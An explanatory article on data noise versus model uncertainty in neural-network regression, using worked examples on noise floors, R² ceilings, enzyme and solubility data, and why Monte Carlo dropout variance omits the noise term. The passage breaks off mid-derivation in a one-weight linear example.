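# Data noise and model uncertainty in neural-network regression: why Monte Carlo dropout leaves out the noise

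## Two reasons a prediction misses: noisy data and an uncertain model

Regression is the task of predicting a number from a set of inputs, such as the price of a house from its size and location. A neural network, a function with many adjustable weights, learns this task from examples that pair the inputs with an observed number, called the label. Once trained, an ordinary regression network returns one number for each new case, with no range around it, but people who must act on a prediction usually need a range. A popular way to get one is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the trained network many times with random units switched off and treats the variation in the outputs as uncertainty. A prediction can miss because the data are noisy or because the model is uncertain, and this variation reflects only the model's uncertainty.

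A prediction can miss because the data are noisy. Two houses of the same size on the same street can sell for different prices, and no function of size and street can predict both correctly. A prediction can also miss because the model is uncertain. With limited examples, training may produce a function that gets even the average price of such houses wrong.

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, start from the usual way of writing this down:

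y = f(x) + ε

Here x stands for the inputs, y for the label, f for an unknown function and ε for the noise. If the noise averages out to zero at every input, f(x) is the conditional mean, the average label among all cases with the same input. Data noise, which the literature calls aleatoric uncertainty, is the variation in the label that remains among cases with identical inputs. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about which function relates inputs to labels. If f̂(x) is the output of the trained network, its miss on a new case is the sum of one part from each source:

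y − f̂(x) = ε + (f(x) − f̂(x))

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a vocabulary question. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as whether a coin will land heads or tails. Learning more, for example by checking a dictionary, can remove only the uncertainty about the word.

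Data noise can have the same spread for every input (homoscedastic noise) or a spread that depends on the input (heteroscedastic noise). Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, illustrate the second kind with a network that estimates distance from a photograph. A richly textured scene with strong vanishing lines should allow a confident estimate, but a blank wall should not.

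Researchers still dispute exactly how to define data noise and model uncertainty. Sluijterman and colleagues use "model uncertainty" only for the possibility that the true function lies outside everything the network can represent, and give another name to the failure to find the best function within that range. Here, as in Kendall and Gal, the term covers all epistemic uncertainty. More or better data can reduce this uncertainty, but Kendall and Gal go slightly too far in saying that it "can be explained away given enough data", a description most of the field repeats in some version. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case in which every training example comes from one region, where the labels are coin flips, while a hidden bit fixes the label in a second region. The bit stays unknown however many examples come from the first region, but a single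 observation from the second reveals it completely.

### What squared-error training aims at

Most regression networks learn by adjusting their weights until the average squared difference between label and prediction is as small as possible. What function does that procedure aim at? Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, answer with a few lines of algebra. Fix one input x and consider any candidate prediction a. Add and subtract the conditional mean inside the square:

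(y − a)² = (y − f(x))² + 2(y − f(x))(f(x) − a) + (f(x) − a)²

Now average over all the labels that can occur at this input. The first term becomes the noise variance, σ²(x). The middle term vanishes, because y − f(x) averages to zero and the other factor is a fixed number. What remains is

expected squared error = σ²(x) + (f(x) − a)²

Only the second term depends on the prediction, and it is zero when a = f(x), so the target of squared-error training is the conditional mean. The noise variance adds a constant to the loss, which raises the minimum loss but does not change which function achieves it.

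For example, suppose the label at some input is 8 half the time and 12 the other half, so that its mean is 10 and the noise variance is 4. A prediction of 10 has an expected squared error of 4, and a prediction of 11 has one of 5. If the labels are instead 0 and 20, the two errors are 100 and 101. The second case is much noisier, but predicting 11 instead of 10 still raises the expected error by 1. The best prediction is 10 in both cases, so a perfectly trained network would output 10 in both.

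*Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) shows that a very flexible network trained by least squares on unlimited data yields two statistics. The network's output is the conditional mean, and the loss left at the minimum is the average noise variance. This variance is a single figure for the whole dataset, and it appears in the training loss, not in the predictions a user sees. With a finite dataset, the leftover loss can also underestimate the noise, because a flexible network can fit some of the noise in its training labels.

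Minimising squared error also finds the most likely weights if we assume that labels follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around the network's output, with one fixed variance for all cases. The variance doesn't affect which weights are best, so practitioners can set it to any value. Thuy, Loginova and Benoit (2024), in *Active Learning to Guide Labeling Efforts for Question Difficulty Estimation*, set the standard deviation to 1 and note that a standard network, which outputs only the mean, captures no uncertainty. Kendall and Gal remark that people often fold the noise parameter into the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and then ignore it.

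### Noise plus the error of the estimated mean

With the trained network's output f̂(x) in place of a, the algebra above splits the expected squared error on new cases:

expected squared error = σ²(x) + (f̂(x) − f(x))²

Geman and colleagues point out that the first term depends on neither the training data nor the network. It sets a noise floor, the lowest expected error that any model can reach on these labels with these inputs. Measuring that floor for a real dataset is a separate problem. The second term is the squared error of the estimated mean. Averaged over all the training sets one might have collected, it splits into squared bias and variance. Bias is the difference between the trained networks' average prediction and the true mean, and variance measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to the next.

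In practice nobody knows f(x), and the second term has to be guessed from the range of functions that still look plausible after training. The law of total variance does the bookkeeping. Let W stand for one plausible setting of the weights. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) gives the law in this form:

predictive variance = E[ Var(y | x, W) ] + Var( E[ y | x, W ] )

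Predictive variance is the variance of a new label under the model. The outer average and outer variance are both taken over the plausible settings W. The first term, the data noise, is how much labels scatter around each plausible function, averaged over those functions. The second term, the model uncertainty, is how much the functions' predicted means vary.

Suppose two equally plausible functions predict 9 and 11 for one case, each with a noise variance of 4. The noise term is 4 and the disagreement term is 1, so the predictive variance is 5. If further training data brings both functions to 10, the disagreement term falls to zero, but the predictive variance is still 4. Anyone who looked only at the disagreement would report no uncertainty about a label with a standard deviation of 2. Thuy and colleagues describe the variance across dropout passes as an approximation to the epistemic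 part alone, so a user who treats that variance as the whole error leaves out the noise in the same way.

The plausible functions can agree with each other and all be wrong. If they all have the same bias, the disagreement term is small while the squared error of their mean is large. The two terms are also less independent than the formula makes them look. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) obtains the epistemic part of a linear regression by subtracting the noise variance from the total, and concludes that this part has nothing to do with the noise. That is reasonable as a description of what is left after the subtraction, but it goes too far as a claim about learning, because noisy labels rule out fewer candidate functions than the same number of clean ones.

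### An interval for the mean and an interval for the next reading

The simplest regression has no inputs. Suppose someone takes 100 readings of a quantity, finds that they have a standard deviation of 2, and uses their average to predict the next one. The uncertainty of the average is 2/√100 = 0.2, but the difference between the next reading and the average has a standard deviation of √(2² + 0.2²) ≈ 2.01. Data noise accounts for 99% of the predictive variance in this example.

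These two numbers lead to two different intervals. A confidence interval for the mean should contain the true average. A prediction interval should contain a new observation. NIST's *Prediction Limits*, a page of software documentation from the American standards institute, gives the half-width of the prediction interval as t × s × √(1/n + 1/m), where s is the standard deviation of the n readings in hand, m is the number of new readings whose average one wants to predict, and t is a multiplier close to 2 for 95% intervals. A single new reading means m = 1. As m grows without limit, the term 1/m disappears and the formula turns into the interval for the mean. Applied to readings with a standard deviation of 2 and bell-shaped noise, it gives these figures:

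| Number of readings | 95% interval for the mean | 95% interval for the next reading | Share of new readings inside the interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±0.83 | ±4.21 | 31% |
| 100 | ±0.40 | ±3.99 | 16% |
| 10,000 | ±0.04 | ±3.92 | under 2% |

The last column shows the result of using the interval for the mean as a range for new observations. With 100 readings, about five out of six new observations fall outside the range. More data increases that share, because the interval shrinks around the average while the readings scatter as widely as before.

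The same is true when a prediction depends on an input. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a page from a statistics course, predicts skin cancer mortality from latitude with a straight line. For a single location at 40 degrees north, the 95% prediction interval runs from about 111 to 189 deaths per 10 million people. If the true mean at that latitude were known to be 150, with a variance of 400, the range would still be 110 to 190. Knowing the mean exactly makes almost no difference here, because nearly all the width comes from differences between places at the same latitude. The formula for the prediction interval has one more term than the formula for the mean's confidence interval. This term, the estimated noise variance, keeps the prediction interval from shrinking towards zero width however large the sample grows.

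*Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) makes the same distinction for neural networks. Model uncertainty alone determines the confidence interval, while the prediction interval also depends on data noise. A physicist who takes noisy measurements of a process may care only about the underlying function, in which case the confidence interval is correct. A buyer who wants to know what a particular house will cost needs the prediction interval, which is wider because it includes the noise.

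### Irreducible with respect to which inputs?

The data noise that textbooks often call irreducible is fixed only for a given set of inputs, and choosing different inputs can reduce it. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses only a house's price and floor area to predict whether it will sell within a month. Many houses with the same price and floor area have different outcomes, and the difference is noise because these inputs can't explain it. Adding the location makes much of the difference predictable.

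The law of total variance shows what has happened. Let z be an input that the model did not have before. Among cases with the same x,

Var(y | x) = E[ Var(y | x, z) ] + Var( E[ y | x, z ] )

with the outer average and variance now running over the values of z. Without z, both terms on the right count as noise. With z, the second term becomes part of the function to be learned, and only the first remains noise. On average, then, a new input can lower the data noise or leave it alone, but never raise it. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) proves the corresponding result for entropy, another measure of uncertainty, and adds that the noise falls only if the new input carries information about the label that the old ones lacked. The guarantee covers the average and not each case. A house in an erratic neighbourhood may well be harder to predict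 once its location is on record.

Almost all of the apparent noise in a dataset can come from information missing from the inputs. In *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression*, Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues (2025) predicted how much useful work Google's computing clusters do per unit of resources. They first grouped test cases that had identical entries in a conventional table of scheduler settings and measured the variance of the labels within each group. The average of these variances is the lowest mean squared error that any model restricted to that table can reach. They then trained a fairly small language model on text records that also included the time window, the hardware and the profiles of individual jobs. Its mean squared error was a hundred times lower than the table's minimum.

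Akhauri and colleagues call the part due to missing inputs epistemic, since someone with the full record could remove it. For a model that sees only the table, it behaves like data noise because more rows of the same table do not reduce it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, treat the division between data noise and model uncertainty as a modelling convention and observe that the same variability can count as either, depending on the model class and the inputs. For putting a range on a fixed network's predictions, the practical rule is to count as noise whatever that network's inputs leave unexplained.

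Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that adding inputs reduces data noise but increases model uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. With few examples, the increase in model uncertainty can outweigh the reduction in noise.

A better instrument can also lower the noise. Suppose the standard deviation of 2 in the 100 readings came from a gauge error of 1.6 and real variation of 1.2 between the objects measured (the variances, 2.56 and 1.44, add up to 4). An exact gauge would cut the scatter of the next reading from 2 to 1.2, but taking more readings with the old gauge would not. A range for the next reading on the old gauge has to account for the full standard deviation of 2, while a range for the true size of the next object has to account for only the 1.2, plus the uncertainty of the average.

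## Estimating how much noise the data contain

The most direct way to estimate data noise is to measure the same case more than once. The true average is the same each time, so any difference between the readings is noise. The estimated noise variance is the sum of squared deviations of the readings from their own case's mean, over all cases with repeats, divided by the number of readings minus the number of cases. With two readings per case, this is the average of half the squared difference between them. For example, if three cases give readings of 10 and 12, 15 and 15, and 21 and 17, half the squared differences are 2, 0 and 8, so the estimated noise variance is 3.3.

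That number is also the floor on mean squared error. Its square root, 1.8, is the floor on the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is in the same units as the label. Three pairs are far too few for a usable estimate, but fifty pairs give a noise variance with a standard error of about 20% if the noise is bell-shaped. The variances should be averaged before taking the square root, because averaging standard deviations from small groups gives too low a figure.

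### From a noise variance to a ceiling on R²

People often report a model's performance as R², the share of the variance in the labels that the predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average label scores 0. Li, Zrimec and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of regression models as a function of experiment noise*, worked out how high R² can go when the labels are noisy. For m test cases with labels y, predictions ŷ and average label ȳ,

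R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Suppose a model has found the true function. Every remaining miss is then noise, so the upper sum is on average m times the noise variance. The lower sum is about m times the variance of the observed labels, noise included. Dividing one by the other gives

highest expected R² ≈ 1 − noise variance / label variance

The full formula multiplies the ratio by m/(m − 3), which makes almost no difference with thousands of cases. The derivation also treats the two sums as independent. Both contain the same noise, but this hardly matters in a large sample.

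The R² ceiling is an expected value, not a strict bound. A perfect model can score above it if the noise in the test set happens to be small, or below it if the noise is large. With 100 test cases and normally distributed noise of constant variance, the mean squared error of a perfect model has a standard deviation of 14% of the floor. The two variances in the formula are also estimated with error. Li and colleagues checked the formula on 1,000 artificial datasets with a known function, and the R² of a trained model was always below the ceiling or close to it.

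### A ceiling of 0.77 for enzyme temperatures

Li and colleagues then tried to predict the temperature at which an enzyme works best. They took 5,343 enzymes from BRENDA, a database of published enzyme measurements, and estimated the noise from enzymes measured in several experiments. The standard deviation was 7.84 °C for the noise and 16.32 °C for the labels. The ratio of the variances is (7.84/16.32)² = 0.23, so the ceiling is 1 − 0.23 = 0.77.

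The best of six kinds of model, trained on features computed from the enzymes' protein sequences, reached an R² of 0.42, which corresponds to an RMSE of about 12.4 °C. Noise alone would account for an RMSE of only 7.84 °C, so better inputs or a better model could have reduced the error.

Adding the temperature at which each enzyme's source organism grows best raised R² to 0.56. This temperature was available for only 2,917 of the enzymes, and the ceiling for that smaller set was 0.79, so some of the improvement may come from the change of sample.

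Li and colleagues next cleaned the labels. They dropped entries that were less likely to be true optima, as well as enzymes whose published values conflicted. The estimated noise fell from 7.84 to 7.22 °C, the ceiling on R² rose to 0.86 and the best R² to 0.61. They estimated the noise before dropping the enzymes with conflicting values. Estimating it afterwards would have made the remaining data look cleaner than they were.

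The higher R² after cleaning overstates the improvement. If the spread of labels had stayed the same, the reduction in noise would have raised the ceiling on R² from 0.79 to only about 0.82. The ceiling of 0.86 implies that the spread also grew, from about 17 to 19 °C. Based on the rounded figures, the best model's RMSE went from roughly 11.4 to 12.0 °C, so its typical error did not fall even though R² rose. The noise variance is therefore a better basis for an error range than R², which also depends on how varied the cases are.

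Cleaning improved R² only when the inputs included growth temperature. A simulation with ten relevant inputs gave a similar result: removing the noisiest labels did not help a model given two of the inputs, but clearly helped models given eight or ten. So better inputs are likely to help more than cleaner labels when a model is far below its ceiling. If the ceiling is low, better inputs can't help much, but less noisy labels, such as averages over more repeated measurements, would raise the ceiling. In another dataset, the melting temperatures of human proteins had noise of 5.49 °C and a label spread of 6.57 °C, which puts the ceiling at about 0.30.

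The enzyme ceiling holds only if the inputs contain everything relevant about the enzyme. Repeated measurements of one enzyme don't capture noise from missing inputs, so a network's real ceiling may be lower. Capturing all of the noise requires different cases with identical inputs, like the groups of identical table entries that Akhauri and colleagues used for Google's computing clusters.

### Common mistakes with repeated measurements

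Two repeat readings both contain noise, so if their errors are independent, the variance of their difference is 2σ², twice the noise variance of one reading. A common mistake is to treat the whole difference as the noise in one reading. Li and colleagues found this mistake in an earlier formula by Fariselli and co-workers, who took the best possible model to be a second set of measurements under identical conditions. Their assumption gives a ceiling of 1 − 2σ²/(label variance), or 0.54 for the enzymes instead of 0.77. A good model can do better than a second measurement because it predicts the average without adding fresh noise, and trained models exceeded the Fariselli ceiling in the simulations.

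Averaging causes the opposite problem. The mean of n independent readings has a noise variance of σ²/n, so averaged labels are less noisy than single readings. Li and colleagues showed this with yeast gene activity, where each label was an average over many experiments. With five experiments or fewer per label, the ceiling on R² was 0.9 or lower, and with 100 or more it was above 0.99. The R² of their linear models rose from 0.62 with three experiments to above 0.7 with 50 or more.

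The noise estimate has to match the type of label the range is meant to cover. A range for one new reading needs the full σ², even if the network trained on averages. In the enzyme study, some labels were averages of several published values, but the noise estimate was the variance of single values, so the ceiling of 0.77 is probably a little too low.

Dividing by n also assumes that the errors are independent, which is often false within one laboratory. A badly calibrated instrument or an impure sample shifts every reading in the same direction. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 between laboratories and 0.2 between repeats within a laboratory. A single reading from a new laboratory then has a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.54. Averaging a hundred readings there would reduce it only to 0.50, but someone who estimated the noise from repeats in a single laboratory would report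 0.2.

A network can also learn an error shared by all the data from one source. If one laboratory measured all the compounds of a certain type and its values are all too high, the network can't distinguish that error from a property of the compounds. It will reproduce the error and score well on test data from the same laboratory. Its test error may even fall below the noise floor estimated from disagreement between laboratories, but its predictions for those compounds will be too high when compared with data from elsewhere.

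### How noisy are solubility measurements?

All of these problems appear in a dispute about solubility, the amount of a substance that dissolves in a given liquid. Chemists work with its base-10 logarithm, log S, so an error of 1 in log S means the solubility is off by a factor of ten. Older studies put the typical error of published log S values in water at about 0.6 or higher. *Multi-lab intrinsic solubility measurement reproducibility in CheqSol and shake-flask methods* explains that this figure suggested prediction methods were approaching the limit set by experimental error.

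The first Solubility Challenge, a prediction contest launched in 2008, gave reason to doubt that noise in the data was what limited the models. According to *Blinded Predictions and Post Hoc Analysis of the Second Solubility Challenge Data*, the best models had errors of 0.7 to 1.1 on data with a reported measurement error of only about 0.05. Later studies put the measurement error about four times higher, still far below the models' errors. Palmer and Mitchell also compared models built from different measurements of the same molecules and concluded that the methods, not the data, limited accuracy.

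Attia, Burns and colleagues (2025) reopened the question for organic solvents in *Data-driven organic solubility prediction at the limit of aleatoric uncertainty*. They trained two quite different networks on BigSolDB, a large database of published measurements, and tested them on molecules the networks had not seen. Both had an RMSE of 0.83 on one test set, and the better one had 0.95 on another. Attia and colleagues estimated the noise limit at 0.5 to 1, mostly from studies of solubility in water. They concluded that their models were close to this limit and argued that further progress would need more accurate data.

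Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *SC3*, came to the opposite conclusion. They cleaned a later version of the same database, estimated the noise floor at 0.106 and tested 31 models. The best model had an error of 0.561, about five times the floor.

*DISSOLVR*, another solubility paper by five members of the SC3 team (Ramani, Arora and colleagues, 2026), gives a different limit, 0.6 to 0.8. They call it an upper bound because it comes from disagreement between laboratories, and they note that the scatter within a single well-run laboratory is often 0.2 or less.

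#### Three floors that measure different things

The floor of 0.106 in SC3 is an average absolute gap between sources, not a standard deviation. Ramani and colleagues looked for combinations of substance and solvent that at least two independent sources had measured. They fitted a smooth curve of solubility against temperature to each source's data, measured the absolute gap between the curves at steps of one degree, and averaged the gaps over 481 combinations. Before computing the floor, they merged sources that appeared to have copied each other's data, since copies would make the noise look too small. They also left out sources that disagreed strongly with the others.

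The figure of five times the floor therefore compares an RMSE with a mean absolute gap. The root mean square gap, which gives large disagreements more weight, is 0.182. Restoring the unreliable sources raises the number of combinations only from 481 to 511 but nearly doubles the root mean square gap, to 0.356, so a few bad sources account for much of the noise.

Attia and colleagues also made their own estimate from 34 solutions that appeared in more than one source. They report an average standard deviation of 0.34 and an RMSE of 0.75, and compare the RMSE with their models' errors. If this RMSE is the typical difference between two sources, as it appears to be, it includes the noise of both. Dividing by √2 gives 0.53 for one source. The table applies the same division to the gaps in SC3, on the assumption that the sources' errors are independent and equally large.

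| Source | Reported figure | What it measures | Noise in one source's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attia and colleagues | 0.5–1 | Published disagreement between laboratories, mostly for water | About 0.5–1 |
| Attia and colleagues | 0.75 | Root mean square difference between sources, 34 solutions | 0.53 |
| Ramani and colleagues, SC3 | 0.106 | Mean absolute gap between fitted curves, unreliable sources left out | 0.13 |
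| Ramani and colleagues, SC3 | 0.158 | The same, unreliable sources included | 0.25 |
| Ramani and colleagues, DISSOLVR | 0.6–0.8 | Published disagreement between laboratories | At most 0.6–0.8 |

Putting the figures on the same scale removes only part of the difference between them. The rest probably comes from the choice of data. The 34 solutions contain only eight dissolved substances, so a few bad measurements could dominate the result. The SC3 floor is probably too low for uncurated data, because leaving out sources that disagree necessarily reduces the measured disagreement. Fitting smooth curves also removes some of the random scatter, and comparing laboratories cannot reveal an error that they all share.

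In SC3, Ramani and colleagues explain the older figure of 0.6 to 0.8 as a worst case that matches the top 5 to 10% of their own gaps. That explanation is doubtful, because one of the older studies that Attia and colleagues cite found an average standard deviation of 0.58 across 411 compounds. The older figures therefore describe typical disagreement in different and less carefully filtered data.

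#### Are the models near the limit?

Even by Attia and colleagues' own figures, their models are not very close to the limit set by the noise. A noise level of 0.53 accounts for about 40% of the squared error on the test set where their RMSE was 0.83, and about 30% on the other test set. The factor of two matters a lot, because using 0.75 as the noise level would raise the first share to about 80%.

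A better test is to score the models on cleaner labels. If noise in the test set causes most of the error, the error should fall sharply. Vermeire and Green (2020), in *Transfer learning for solvation free energies*, saw this with a related quantity, the energy change when a molecule moves from a gas into a solvent. Their RMSE was 0.44 kcal/mol on ordinary test data, but 0.14 on 629 combinations of molecule and solvent with at least three measurements that agreed closely. Some of the drop may have come from easier cases, since laboratories tend to measure common molecules most often, but a threefold drop is hard to explain without a large contribution from noise.

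Solubility models don't improve in this way when the test labels are cleaner. In *DISSOLVR*, the error was 0.90 on a set of 100 drugs whose measurements are reproducible to about 0.17, so noise accounts for less than 4% of the squared error. In *SC3*, the large pretrained model ChemFM had an error of 0.714 on the broadest set of test labels and 0.785 on the set where laboratories agreed best. These results on clean labels show that the models themselves still cause most of the error, although Attia and colleagues are right that noisy test labels make progress harder to see.

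#### An error of 0.22 on the training database

Attia and colleagues also report that one of their networks had an RMSE of only 0.22 on BigSolDB itself, which seems to contradict their own noise limit. If the labels contain noise of 0.5 or more, a network that predicted the true averages could not have an RMSE that low.

However, the RMSE of 0.22 combines training and validation data, and 95% of the data were for training, where a flexible network can fit the noise. If the network had fitted every training label perfectly, an RMSE of 0.98 on the remaining 5% would still give a combined RMSE of 0.22. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the combined figure about performance on new molecules.

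The network may also have learned errors that the labels share. BigSolDB consists mostly of series in which one source measured one substance in one solvent at about ten temperatures. If an impure sample shifts a whole series, the network can learn the shift as if it were a property of the substance. Attia and colleagues say that errors in solubility measurements are typically systematic. The network's error on such data can therefore be low even if measurements from different laboratories differ widely, and it would be a mistake to use 0.22 as the noise level for a measurement made elsewhere.

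### Estimating noise without repeats

Many datasets contain no repeats at all. One substitute is to compare cases with nearly identical inputs. For two such cases with independent noise of equal variance,

½ × average (y₁ − y₂)² = σ² + ½ × average (f(x₁) − f(x₂))²

Half the squared difference between the outputs of two neighbouring cases estimates the noise variance, but it also includes the real difference between the cases, so the estimate is too high on average unless the function barely changes between them. If the noise variance is 4 and the neighbours' true averages differ by 1, the expected estimate is 4.5. Plotting the halved squared differences against the distance between inputs and extending the trend to zero distance can reduce this error. With many input variables, though, even the nearest neighbours may be far apart.

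The function can also change abruptly between inputs that look almost the same. Ramani and colleagues examined groups of molecules that differ only in the spatial arrangement of their atoms. In 10 of 15 groups, the typical difference in measured log S was between 0.29 and 1.31, several times the floor in SC3. They could not tell whether the cause was different crystal forms, differences between laboratories or mislabelled samples. Only a network whose inputs include the spatial arrangement could predict any of the difference.

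Comparing neighbours' labels can also underestimate the noise, because two similar cases often come from the same laboratory. Subtracting one label from the other cancels any error they share.

Another approach is to train the model on more data and see where its error levels off. If more examples no longer help, the remaining error might be noise. Attia and colleagues found that the error on one of their test sets stopped falling after about 500 experiments, or 5,000 data points, and interpreted this as the noise limit. They pointed out that two different kinds of network reached the same level and that larger pretrained models did worse. But models trained on the same data can have the same weaknesses, and a better model could still exist even though some larger ones did worse.

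Ramani and colleagues tested this reading in SC3. They trained models on seven fractions of the data and fitted the curve

RMSE(N) = aN^(−b) + c

where N is the number of training examples and c is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The fitted values of c were 0.28 to 0.77 above the measurement floors. More data of the same kind would therefore leave a large error that noise does not explain. They blame the way the models represent molecules.

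A learning curve can flatten because of noise. In the study by Vermeire and Green, the error of models trained only on experimental data fell only from 0.52 to 0.47 kcal/mol as the dataset grew beyond about 4,600 points. The test on cleaner labels showed that the models were much more accurate than the curve suggested. The level at which a curve flattens is an upper limit on the noise, because it also includes any model error that more examples can't remove.

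By the same reasoning, a model's test error gives an approximate upper limit on the noise variance in any dataset, because the mean squared error on new cases is on average at least as large as the noise variance. Using this error as an estimate of the noise, rather than a limit, has its own problems. Li and colleagues applied the limit to the growth of 971 yeast strains under 35 conditions, for which they had no repeat measurements. They assumed equal noise in every condition and took the lowest limit that any of their models gave, a standard deviation of 0.076. For one condition, this put the R² ceiling above 0.97, which left plenty of room for a better model. For another, where the strains hardly differed in growth, the ceiling could be anywhere between 0.05 and 1.

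## What Monte Carlo dropout computes and where the noise drops out

Researchers first used dropout to prevent overfitting, in which a network fits the noise in its training labels and then predicts new cases badly. A network consists of layers of units, each of which computes a number from the outputs of the layer before. During training, dropout switches off a random selection of these units. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) describe the procedure in the appendix to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. For each training example, the computer draws a 1 or a 0 for every unit. These numbers form a mask, and the probability q of drawing a 1 is called the keep probability. The computer multiplies each unit's output by its number in the mask, so a unit with a 0 contributes nothing to the prediction. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error of that prediction.

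Many programs also divide the outputs of the remaining units by q, which keeps the average output the same. With q = 0.9, a unit whose output is 9 passes on 10 90% of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 9. In ordinary use, dropout stops after training, so all units stay on and the network returns one prediction for each case.

Monte Carlo dropout leaves the masks on after training. For each new case, the procedure is as follows:

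1. Draw a random mask and run the network with it, which gives one prediction.
2. Repeat this T times, with a new mask for each pass.
3. Use the average of the T outputs as the prediction.
4. Compute the variance of the T outputs, which is the dropout variance.

For example, if five passes give 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2, the prediction is 10.0 and the dropout variance is 0.02, which is a standard deviation of 0.14. Five passes are too few in practice. If the outputs are roughly bell-shaped, the standard error of the variance estimate is about 47% with ten passes and about 14% with a hundred. The method needs no retraining, and the passes can run in parallel.

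### Why the passes might measure uncertainty

The outputs vary because the masks vary, which has no obvious connection to uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) gave a reason to connect the two. They state their result for deep Gaussian processes, a type of probability distribution over functions. Gal's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), gives a simpler version that starts from a Bayesian neural network.

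A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. The distribution before training is the prior. Combining it with the training data gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each setting is after training. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size, so Gal and Ghahramani approximate it with a distribution that dropout already provides.

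Switching off a unit is equivalent to setting all the weights that carry its output to the next layer to zero. Each mask therefore turns the trained weights into a new set of weights, some of them zero. Drawing masks at random amounts to drawing sets of weights from a dropout distribution that depends only on the trained weights and the keep probability. In a blog post also titled *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), Gal points out that one mask, used for every input, gives one complete function. Plotting plausible functions therefore requires holding each mask fixed across inputs. For estimating the mean and variance at each input, it is better to draw new masks for every input.

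The second ingredient is a likelihood, an assumption about how labels scatter around the network's output. If f_W(x) is the output with weights W, Gal and Ghahramani assume

y = f_W(x) + Gaussian noise with variance 1/τ

The precision τ is one divided by the noise variance. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 has a variance of 25 and a precision of 0.04. The model assumes the noise variance is the same for every input.

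The next step is to find trained weights that bring the dropout distribution as close as possible to the posterior. Gal and Ghahramani measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Minimising it is equivalent to minimising

−(average log-likelihood of the training labels over all masks) + KL(dropout distribution ‖ prior)

With Gaussian noise, the log-likelihood of one label under one mask is −(τ/2)(y − f_W(x))² plus a constant. Gal and Ghahramani estimate the average over masks with one random mask per example. They approximate the KL term by a penalty on the squared weights, and divide everything by τN, where N is the number of training examples. This gives

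(1/2N) Σ (y − f_W(x))² + λ × (sum of squared weights)

where λ sets the strength of the weight decay. This is the usual loss for training with dropout. Anyone who has trained a network this way has therefore already fitted an approximate posterior, and each dropout pass is a prediction from one plausible set of weights.

To predict a new label, the model averages over these sets of weights and allows for the noise around each prediction. Its mean is the average of the passes, and its variance is

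predictive variance ≈ 1/τ + dropout variance

This is the law of total variance again, with each dropout pass as one plausible function. The assumed noise variance is 1/τ for every pass, so its average is also 1/τ. The dropout variance is the variance of the predicted means across passes.

Researchers dispute how good the approximation is. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, cite papers that question whether the method is Bayesian at all and others that find large differences from more exact posteriors. Gal acknowledges that the scale of the uncertainty is not calibrated and that this kind of approximation tends to underestimate the variance, but did not find the underestimate to be a serious problem in practice. These objections concern the second term of the formula, and the first term would still have to be added even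 if the posterior were perfect.

### How the noise term gets lost

The training loss contains τ only indirectly, through the weight decay. For the two versions of the loss to match, the weight decay must satisfy

λ = q l² / (2Nτ)

where l is the prior length-scale, which expresses how smooth the function should be before anyone has seen the data. A short length-scale allows a more erratic function.

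If we assume a noise variance four times as large, τ falls to a quarter of its value. If we also halve the length-scale, l² falls to a quarter and λ stays the same. The loss is then identical, and so are the trained weights and the outputs under every mask. The same passes are therefore compatible with a noise standard deviation of 1 or 2, and we cannot tell from them which is right.

Most practitioners try several values of λ and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data, without ever choosing τ. Kendall and Gal describe this habit of ignoring the noise parameter. It doesn't harm the prediction itself, but it matters when someone uses the passes to compute a range for new labels.

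To simulate a new label from the model, one draws a mask, runs the network to get a mean, and adds a random number with variance 1/τ. Monte Carlo dropout, as commonly used, omits the last step. The passes therefore sample possible means, and their variance does not include the scatter of labels around each mean. Leaving out 1/τ is equivalent to making τ infinite, which is correct only if the labels have no noise.

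This omission appears even in an early conference poster by the method's inventors. *What my deep model doesn't know* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gives the variance formula with the noise term, but the Python code below it runs the network ten times and computes the mean and variance of the outputs without adding 1/τ. A reader who copied the code would get the dropout variance alone. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) correctly describes the band of dropout passes as model uncertainty only, and adds the data noise before counting how many test observations fall inside the widened band.

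### A linear example

A network with one weight is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose the labels follow

y = ax + ε

where the noise ε has mean zero and variance σ² and is independent of x, and the inputs are scaled so that the average of x² is 1. The network multiplies the input by a weight w, and dropout acts on the input. If z is the mask, equal to 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, the output of one pass is wxz/q.

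Training looks for the weight with the lowest squared error, averaged over inputs, noise and masks. The noise is independent of everything else, so it contributes σ² and nothing more:

expected loss = σ² + average of (a − wz/q)²

The average of z/q is 1, and the average of (z/q)² is 1/q. Expanding the square gives

expected loss = σ² + a² − 2aw + w²/q

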